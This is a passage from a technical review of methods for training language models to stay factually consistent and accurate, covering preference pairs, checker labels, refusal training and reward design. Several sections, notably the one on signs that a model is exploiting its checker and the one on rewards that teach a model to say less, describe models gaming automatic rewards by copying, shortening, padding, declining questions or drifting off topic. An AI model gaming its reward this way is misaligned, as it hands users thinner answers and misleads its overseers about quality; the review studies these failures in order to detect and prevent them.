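With labels from checkers, pairs of similar summaries worked best. The DPO loss helps explain this. Tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both summaries and cancel out, so training concentrates on the words that differ. When the summaries are less alike, much of the training signal may be about style or length. But a mislabeled pair of similar summaries directly trains the model to prefer the error.

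Using one checker was less reliable than using two. Training on the closest pairs with SummaC's labels alone lowered DeepSeek's AlignScore on Reddit from 89.1 to 85.6. With labels from both checkers, every model improved even before the researchers removed the cases where the checkers disagreed. Removing those cases raised the score in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five, four of them on Reddit. The largest gain was for BART on XSum, from 78.5 to 86.6.

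It is surprising that SummaC helped at all with such similar pairs, because in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests its scores did not rise when people corrected the errors in a summary with minimal edits. SummaC may have picked up other differences that accompanied better consistency, or AlignScore, which works in a similar way, may have rewarded the same surface features. FactCC scores rose too, but FactCC is another entailment checker, and no people checked the summaries for errors. An AlignScore of 86.6 therefore does not mean that the articles supported 87% of BART's summaries.

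In seven of eight comparisons, GPT-4o-mini also preferred the summaries that models wrote before they were trained on human preferences, again mainly because they were more detailed. Its instructions called for the most important points without unnecessary detail, so it may have counted some of the details missing from the other summaries as important. Ye and colleagues did not measure how many of those details the source supported.

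### Adding errors to good summaries

A team can also make pairs by damaging good summaries, so it knows in advance which one is worse. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used this approach at JPMorgan Chase in *TrueBrief*. Small models are attractive there because they can run without sending data to another company. A language model replaced names and other details in a reference summary with false ones, then paraphrased some sentences and added unsupported information. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on the pairs with DPO and used GPT-4o to estimate the share of statements that the source supported.

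| Model size | As released | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning only for the two smallest models. The larger models already made few errors, at least as counted by GPT-4o, and may have had little to learn from artificial mistakes.

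The smallest model learned more from rejected summaries with subtle errors than from ones with obvious errors. It scored 0.77 when the rejected summaries had false details and a small amount of added information. When the researchers altered at least half of the text, it scored 0.71, slightly worse than before training. Lakara and colleagues think that a model trained on heavily altered summaries learns to recognise the style of the good ones instead of their consistency. Giving the model three rejected summaries for each good one did not help either.

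### Repairing clinical summaries

A model's own errors may be better training material than planted ones. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write discharge instructions for hospital patients. A detector flagged unsupported content, and the model revised the text until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a fixed limit. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revised text to its first draft. The trained model wrote the instructions in one attempt, without the detector.

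Two clinicians counted the errors without knowing which model had written each text, and the team resolved their disagreements.

| Method | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on doctors' texts | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision with the MedCAT detector | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on revised texts | 7 | 8 | 15 |

DPO reduced the total number of errors by 48%, and the clinicians also rated the texts as more relevant. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the number, which fits Hegselmann and colleagues' finding that doctors' own texts contain facts missing from the notes.

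DPO reduced only unsupported additions. Contradictions stayed at eight, even though revision had cut them to one, so the model did not learn that part of the correction from the pairs. MedCAT links medical terms in the two texts to standard vocabularies, which makes it better suited to finding an added diagnosis than a misreported one. The counts are small, and the result for DPO is the best of several versions. For smaller models, a single clinician counted the errors, which fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B.

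### Combining consistency with other rewards

Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, trained Qwen models to summarise conversations with GRPO. Their reward combined four scores:

reward = 1 × similarity of meaning to the reference + 0.5 × ROUGE + 0.3 × length + 1 × quality

The length score is higher for summaries about as long as the reference. A language model assigns the quality score, which is weighted 40% on covering key information, 30% on understanding what speakers imply, 20% on factual consistency and 10% on conciseness. If all the scores use the same scale, consistency makes up only about 7% of the total reward.

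Even so, adding the quality score to the other three raised the share of supported claims from 68.5% to 83.5% on SAMSum, a collection of English chat conversations, compared with 75.5% for the human-written references. ROUGE-1, the word-overlap score, fell slightly, from 50.8 to 49.8. The comparison tested the quality score as a whole, so it is unclear how much the consistency criterion contributed. The consistency figures came from an automatic detector that did not work for the Chinese conversations the researchers also used. For those conversations, they trained without the quality score and did not measure consistency.

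Adding scores together also lets a policy offset poor consistency with gains elsewhere. With these quality weights, raising coverage by half the scale offsets the worst possible consistency score. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system that answers medical questions from retrieved evidence, avoids this. Each claim must cite evidence, and an answer earns the reward for correctness only if an entailment model finds that its citations support its claims. But a model that almost never passes this check at the start rarely earns the reward and has little to learn from, which may be why the developers first fine-tuned theirs on examples that had passed.

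### Choosing between human and automatic labels

A team testing a checker against human marks should look at each type of error separately, not only at overall accuracy. The entailment model in the Google experiment was good enough to double the human pass rate, yet it missed most of the added names and job titles.

Automatic labels make the most sense when the starting model makes many errors that the checker can detect, as BART and the smallest Qwen models do. If a model rarely makes such errors, even perfect labels from the checker would improve it little. Automatic labels are also the only practical option when training requires a label for every new summary.

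Human labels based on careful checks of each claim are worth paying for when automatic checkers miss the important errors, such as overstatement, or when no good checker exists for the language or subject.

In most cases, combining human and automatic labels is the better choice. Checkers can label the pairs they agree on, and people can label some of the pairs where the checkers disagree, which Ye and colleagues discarded. People should also read a sample of the summaries that every checker passed, because checkers with the same weakness will make the same mistakes. The team can use the errors they find to train a better checker or make new preference pairs. None of these studies compared this combination with human or automatic labels alone.

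### Signs that a model is exploiting its checker

A rising score from an automatic checker is weak evidence that summaries are getting better. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding an empty phrase to a summary often raised the score from a specialised checker more than switching from a small model such as BART to GPT-4 or Gemini did. Teams should therefore watch for other changes in the summaries during training.

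| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A checker kept out of training gives lower scores | DeepSeek's AlignScore fell after training on SummaC's labels alone |
| Summaries become much shorter | The smallest T5 model's summaries shrank to half the length of the references |
| The model copies more of the source | GPT-J copied more with each round of training on its own pairs |
| The same phrase appears in unrelated summaries | Several summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* ended with a question that the post had not asked |
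| One type of error does not decline | The clinical model still made eight contradictions |

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A summary may be shorter because the model has stopped inventing details, and copying can be acceptable in a legal or medical text. To find out whether there is a problem, the team can have people judge the claims in summaries that the checker passed, sampled from several points in training. If the share with errors grows while the checker's score rises, the team should return to an earlier version of the model and correct the checker before training further.

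## Training models that answer from memory

Language models often have to answer questions without a source document, using only what they learned in training. The aim is then factual accuracy rather than consistency with a source. This changes what makes a good training example. A reference summary is a fair target when the article supports it, because the model is given the article too. But a person writing an ideal answer about a little-known actor may look up facts the model never learned, so the model has no basis for producing that answer even if everything in it is true.

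### What unknown facts teach a model

Some researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that training a model to imitate answers containing facts it hasn't learned teaches it to guess. The model can learn the form of these answers without knowing the facts. For example, it can learn that a question about an actor calls for a birthplace and a list of films, and it may then supply these for any actor, even one it knows nothing about.

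Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect with short questions. They counted a fact as unknown to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, if the model got none of 170 attempts right. For instance, when asked where Benedict is, it named various American states but never Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested each copy on new questions.

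The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the copies had memorised everything and did worse on new questions. With half the facts unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With all of them unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and on facts that the original model had reliably got right, from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple formula described the pattern well:

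accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × share of the dataset that is known and learned − 8.3 × share that is unknown and learned

This formula predicts a drop of about 4 points when a model learns the unknown half of a mixed dataset, close to what the researchers measured. Performance also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer questions without knowing the answers.

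Stopping training early and removing the unknown facts each prevented most of the harm. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Without this change, the model got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. With it, the model declined to answer about 41, and got 36 right (7 fewer) and 22 wrong (35 fewer).

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how models answer questions beyond their knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, selected so that the right answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. On new questions beyond its knowledge, the model split its guesses between B and C. They also fine-tuned two models on trivia questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar examples for one model and to the same number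 of randomly chosen examples for the other. Only the first model declined more often as the questions got harder. A team that wants a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge therefore has to find out which questions those are, because adding a fixed number of refusals is not enough.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the damage instead occurs because new facts interfere with similar facts already stored in the model. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million invented names and by at most 4 points after a million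 codes. If the damage came only from the model learning to guess, the codes should have done as much harm as the names.

The two explanations cover different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions it could never answer. The same model can forget where Milan is because of interference and invent a birthplace for an unknown actor because of imitation. The codes are also so unlike real names that a model might learn to guess only when asked about codes.

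Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting by adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself. In their main experiment with real facts, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned the new facts.

### How both stages of training added false claims

These experiments used one-line answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied longer ones, beginning with biographies written by Llama 2 7B. When the pretrained model had access to retrieved documents, 55% of its claims were correct, compared with 39% when it wrote from memory. But supervised fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model, with 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on the biographies written from memory.

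Preference training made the difference much larger. A model trained with DPO to prefer biographies written with documents over those written from memory was only 23.5% correct and made about 35 false claims per biography. When both biographies in a pair came from the model's own memory and an automatic fact-checker chose the better one, the model was 41.6% correct. Training a model to prefer answers full of facts it lacks apparently teaches it to produce claims that look like facts.

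The researchers then trained Llama 2 70B to follow general instructions, first on human-written answers and then with DPO. The fine-tuned model labelled its own answers for DPO, and it favoured long, detailed ones. DPO made biographies 22% longer and added more false claims than true ones. Human labellers have a similar bias towards length.

FLAME changes the training data at both stages:

1. A model sorts the instructions by whether they call for facts. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.
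2. For supervised fine-tuning, the story keeps its human-written answer. The coffee question gets answers that the pretrained model wrote itself, after seeing five similar instructions with human answers.
3. For DPO, the usual preference pairs stay. Each factual instruction also gets a pair made up of the sampled answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims, according to a checker that retrieves evidence. The researchers drop a pair if one answer follows the instruction much better than the other.

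| Llama 2 70B, claims per biography | Correct | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME supervised fine-tuning | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| FLAME supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

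Compared with standard training, FLAME produced biographies with an average of 6.5 fewer false claims and no fewer correct ones. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred FLAME's answers 51% of the time, so they were about as helpful as the standard model's. But the pretrained model still had the highest share of correct claims, and FLAME's DPO stage, like standard DPO, added more false claims than true ones.

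On a broader set of factual questions, standard DPO raised both the number of false claims per answer, from 29.0 to 34.6, and the share of claims that were correct, from 38.6% to 41.6%. Whether this made the model less accurate depends on which of the two measures matters to the user. FLAME did better on both, with 25.5 false claims per answer and 48.7% of claims correct.

### Testing the remedy on newer models

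*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) repeated FLAME's supervised stage with Qwen3-4B and found no improvement over standard fine-tuning. Wikipedia supported 34% of the claims in the model's biographies of 500 people after FLAME, and 36% after standard training. Training a model on its own answers can reinforce the errors in them, and a small model makes many errors.

Their alternative keeps the human answers but removes claims that the pretrained model's own answers don't support. GPT-5-mini split each human answer into claims and wrote five questions about each claim, and the pretrained model answered every question twice. A claim was kept if at least two of the questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each human answer without the claims that failed, or replaced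 it with a refusal if too little was left.

After this training, 56% of the claims in the biographies were supported. The model declined to write biographies of 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 after standard training. The published figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported ones fell from 5,061 to 2,561. A headline score in the study rose from 34 to 76, but it counts every refusal as fully correct.

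The researchers also ran a more controlled test of the guessing hypothesis. They trained three models on the same prompts, including the same 302 refusals, and varied the share of factual claims in the other answers that were known to the model. The model trained with only known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. The one trained with half the claims unknown declined 13, and the one trained with all of them unknown declined 4. Training on unknown claims seems to have cancelled out nearly all the effect of the refusals. The answers also differed in how many claims they contained, which the researchers could not hold constant.

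Preference training has not always had the effect that Lin and colleagues saw. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. From supervised fine-tuning to DPO, the share of claims in its biographies that were supported rose from 31% to 46%, and refusals rose from 9 to 200. On a second test with more varied subjects, the share fell from 77.9% to 76.6%.

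According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the idea to Llama 3 by matching its instruction-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Preference pairs from checked claims

Checking answers by hand is slow because the checker has to do research. A professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes FactTune, a method that replaces human checkers with software.

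The model first writes several responses to each prompt, and GPT-3.5 splits them into claims. One version of FactTune has a small model check each claim against Wikipedia and scores the response by the share of claims that pass. The other version uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and a language model answers it 20 times. If 14 of the answers are 1955 and 6 are 1953, the claim's score can be the share of the most common answer, 0.7. It can also be the chance that an answer drawn at random is right, assuming the shares reflect the true probabilities, which gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The response's score is the average of its claims' scores.

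Both of these confidence scores are assigned to the question, whatever answer the biography gives, so a biography that gives 1953 scores as well on this point as one that gives 1955. The training rewards the model for writing about things it answers consistently, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

FactTune compares every answer to a prompt with every other, and the higher score wins. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, so 288 people were enough for almost 13,000 pairs, which Tian and colleagues then used for DPO. These are the average numbers of claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, with 0.7-style scores in the last row:

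| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical answers, correct | Medical answers, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| FactTune with Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| FactTune with confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

The Wikipedia version cut errors by more than half and added correct claims. But the same kind of checker supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from wording that happens to score well with the checker. The confidence version doesn't have this problem, so its smaller gains are more convincing. GPT-4 also judged its text more fluent than the supervised model's in 75% of comparisons, against 33% for the Wikipedia version. All the people and illnesses had Wikipedia pages, so the results are weak evidence about obscure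 subjects.

*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) applied the checks to individual sentences. The method needs no pairs. It makes a sentence more likely if every claim in it passes and less likely otherwise, and it treats whole answers the same way, based on whether they contain enough supported claims. With Gemma 2B, the main score rose from 62 to 87 out of 100. That score increases as answers approach 100 claims, and most of the gain came from length. The average answer went from 67 claims to 135, while the share of correct claims rose only from 77% to 80%. By these averages, the number of false claims per answer rose from about 15 to 28. For Llama 3 8B, which already wrote long answers, the number of false claims fell from about 34 to 29.

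### When the reward model works from memory

Looking up every claim is too slow for reinforcement learning, which continually scores new answers. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the fact-checker's score without looking anything up. Such a reward model has gaps in its knowledge, and its scores for unfamiliar claims depend on its training examples, just as a language model's answers to unfamiliar questions do.

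The researchers trained one reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, on answers by GPT-3.5. These answers contained many true facts that Llama 2 7B hadn't learned, so the reward model learned that unfamiliar claims often get high scores. They trained a second reward model on answers by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama 2 7B is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

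| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Plots of books and films |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The policies trained with the two reward models made about the same number of true claims, so the improvement came from leaving out false ones. The same problem could arise with human labels. If annotators look up a surprising claim and mark it correct, a reward model that can't look it up may learn to score surprising claims as correct.

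### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring makes hallucinations persist, because developers tune their models to do well on such tests. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing each of 100 questions correctly, guessing earns 20 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that even a blind guess on a four-choice test earns 0.25 points on average.

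If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing on the same 100 questions scores 20 − 80 = −60, so the model does better by declining. In general, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). For a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

Kang and colleagues saw this effect in training. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When they also took away 3 points for "I don't know", the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model increasingly declined to answer. Under that second scheme, answering has a better expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

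Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They think adding separate hallucination tests would do less, because developers compete on the main benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

There are several objections to the argument. The incentive to guess is strong in multiple-choice tests but can be tiny elsewhere. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model gains almost nothing by guessing, yet models still guess on such questions. A benchmark's scoring also affects training only indirectly, unless developers train on the benchmark. Many models also learn from human preferences, and judges tend to prefer confident answers regardless of how benchmarks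 are scored. Interference between facts can also produce wrong answers when there is no incentive to guess.

A penalty also works only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. For a long answer, it has to judge each claim separately, because declining the whole question omits the parts it knows.

### Marking doubtful steps before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use this stage to separate reliable claims from doubtful ones, a method they call calibration-aware generation. They prepare the training data in three steps:

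1. A model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. A checker splits each reasoning step into claims, searches the web for evidence, and labels the step reliable if enough of its claims have support.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new.

Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the shorter answer. When the model is used, it has no checker and must predict the labels itself. For smaller models, a second stage uses a larger trained model to correct their output token by token.

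The main test combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with about 68 for reinforcement learning with a factual reward. Training the model to decline whole questions lowered the score to 24.2. Switching some labels from unreliable to reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

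Luo and colleagues say the answers stayed as informative as before, but answers from the three Qwen models they measured became 56% to 63% shorter. The score doesn't count supported claims beyond the target, so an answer can lose detail without scoring lower. GPT-5 rewrote the training answers and was also the judge.

Giving a model retrieved documents helped far more than this training did. On biographies, the two stages of training together raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 49.6. Retrieved documents alone raised it to 84.4, and documents combined with training raised it to 88.2.

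### Leading models on difficult questions

HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests models on law, medicine, research and programming. It has 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported results from February 2026 for models that have since been replaced. Without web search, the hallucination rate was about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search, the rates fell to about 30% and 38.2%.

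In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models often declined to answer questions about things that did not exist. They were more likely to invent answers about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The researchers attribute this to the models having seen fragments of information about these subjects, enough to prompt an answer but too little to get it right. If so, a model trained to decline only when a name is wholly unfamiliar will still give many wrong answers.

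Search mainly reduced how often the models invented sources. On the research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7%, but the cited source still did not support the claim in 29.5% of cases. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search gave wrong references in 6.4% of cases and cited sources that did not support the claim in 51.6%. Most of the remaining errors on these questions were therefore failures of factual consistency.

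## Rewards that teach a model to say less

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims. A reward that penalises unsupported claims but ignores missing information can therefore teach the model to copy, leave things out or decline to answer. Earlier examples are the GPT-2 version that copied whole sentences in 2019 and the small T5 model whose summaries got shorter under an entailment reward. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured what such models leave out and tested adding coverage to the reward. Models trained this way kept more useful information but were usually somewhat less factually consistent.

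### How saying less earns more

Suppose an answer earns 1 point if the source supports every claim in it and 0 otherwise. At the 5% error rate from an earlier example, an answer with ten claims earns the point about 60% of the time, and an answer with two claims about 90% of the time. A refusal makes no claims, so it always earns the point. A reward equal to the share of supported claims does not penalise length in this way, but the model can still raise its score by keeping only the claims most likely to be supported.

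Most of the studies below used GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It turns each answer's reward into a relative score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

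If the shortest answers in each group tend to earn the point, the model learns to write short answers, even when they contain little information. One unsupported sentence in a long answer also makes the model less likely to write the supported sentences around it.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, observed several of these shortcuts in one model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. They also tried adding a KL penalty or a penalty for copying.

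| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied from the passages | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward rose in all three runs, while the answers included fewer of the expected facts. Copying is a safe way to earn this reward. In a set of human-checked answers, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. When the researchers penalised copying, the model declined to answer most questions and wrote more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

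Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model has not copied it, and it adds information beyond the question. They also compared individual sentences within each group instead of whole answers. Across four models and five sets of questions, models typically made 38% fewer errors among the sentences they wrote themselves and produced 46% more such sentences that were supported. But this reward does not specify which information an answer needs, so a model can earn it with supported sentences about minor points.

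### Paying for support and coverage

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each question a checklist of information a good answer should include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a checklist, and a third model merged the two. Some points were required and others optional. An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it includes. Optional points count only if the answer includes all the required ones, and they can add at most 0.2.

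The researchers trained two small open models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document to answer from. They varied only the reward. Their fullest version was:

reward = 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance

Support is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. Relevance is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, with instructions not to focus on factual accuracy. Suppose a question has five required points and no optional ones, and the policy writes these three answers:

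| Answer | Reward for support alone | Advantage | Mixed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, 1 of 5 points, loses on relevance | 1 | +0.7 | 0.564 | −0.3 |
| Fully supported, 4 of 5 points, wins on relevance | 1 | +0.7 | 0.856 | +1.3 |
| One unsupported sentence, all 5 points, wins on relevance | 0 | −1.4 | 0.42 | −1.1 |

For the second answer, the mixed reward is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.856. Support alone gives the first two answers the same score, so training on it rewards the nearly empty answer as much as the full one. Training on the mixed reward makes the nearly empty answer slightly less likely.

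Under the mixed reward, a fully supported answer still scores at least 0.5, and an answer with an unsupported sentence scores at most 0.5. But a fuller answer is now worth some risk of error. Suppose the model can write the first answer safely, or attempt the second and perhaps make an error. If the reward measured only support, any risk of error would make the first answer the better choice. With the mixed reward, the second answer has the higher expected score if its chance of being fully supported is above about 42%.

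Wang and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions, with two language models as judges. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
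| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Each reward used alone improved the quality it measured and harmed the other. The mixed rewards improved both, but raised support much less than the support reward alone did.

About 70% of the average drop in coverage under the support reward comes from biographies that the model wrote from memory. Coverage on those fell sharply under every reward, including the one for coverage alone, so the drop is not entirely due to the support reward. FACTS Grounding gives a clearer comparison because the model answers from a supplied document. On that test, the support reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 44% to 81% and cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43. With the three-part reward, 58% of answers were fully supported and coverage was 0.75. On the other two tests, the support reward barely changed coverage.

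The second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, responded more strongly. Rewarding support alone raised its share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 51.2% and cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. Rewarding coverage alone gave 14.9% and 0.528, and the three-part reward gave 38.2% and 0.461. The mix without relevance did best overall, with 49.9% of answers fully supported and a coverage of 0.457. That is nearly as much support as the support reward gave, with almost three times the coverage, so a model does not always have to give up much of one for the other.

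In early runs with the support reward, this model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers penalised very short answers. The published results include that penalty, and without it coverage would probably have fallen further.

The researchers also tested the model on two kinds of task that differ from the training prompts. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from a supplied context and scores answers against checklists. In the creative writing test, GPT-4.1 compares the model's text with another model's.

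| Reward | Qwen, CL-bench | Qwen, writing wins | DeepSeek, CL-bench | DeepSeek, writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Support only | 9.0% | 10.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 13.6% | 29.2% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Coverage only | 15.9% | 37.6% | 9.2% | 5.6% |

The support reward made both models worse at both tasks, so its effects extended beyond factual questions. The gains from coverage are harder to interpret because CL-bench uses checklists much like those in training, and a judge of creative writing may simply prefer longer text. The effects may differ in larger models.

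A team can reward coverage without writing checklists. In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the long logs that AI agents produce. During training, a second model received the summary and the log with half of its blocks hidden, and tried to reconstruct the hidden blocks. The reward was the share of hidden content recovered plus the share of the reconstruction that was correct, minus a penalty for length. On a web-search benchmark, an agent scored 0.48 with these summaries, 0.29 with summaries from the same model before training, and 0.52 with the full log. The method scores the reconstruction instead of the summary, so it checks the summary's factual consistency only indirectly.

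### Counting claims and checking relevance

Another option is to reward the number of supported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer from memory:

reward = supported claims / (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × relevance

Software checked each claim against web searches. The weights λ and μ control how much the number of claims and the relevance matter. As in the later study, relevance is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's. The researchers needed the relevance term because a model can raise its reward by changing the subject. In an early run, they asked the model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

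They tested several combinations on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging how often the trained model's answer was better than the original's:

| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
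| Accuracy and number of claims (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone did not make these answers less detailed. One reason may be the "+ 1" in the formula, which slightly favours longer answers: a single supported claim scores 0.5, while 19 supported claims score 0.95. The answers became less relevant instead. Adding a bonus for the number of claims produced the most accurate but least popular answers, because the model filled them with true general statements that had little to do with the question.

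Adding a count of claims to the reward does little to stop a model from saying less if the accuracy term is all or nothing. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study included a reward of this kind with λ at 0.1, and the DeepSeek model's answers still shrank from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.9. At that weight, going from 9 supported sentences to 19 raises the reward by only 0.07, while one unsupported sentence lowers it by a full point.

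### All-or-nothing rewards

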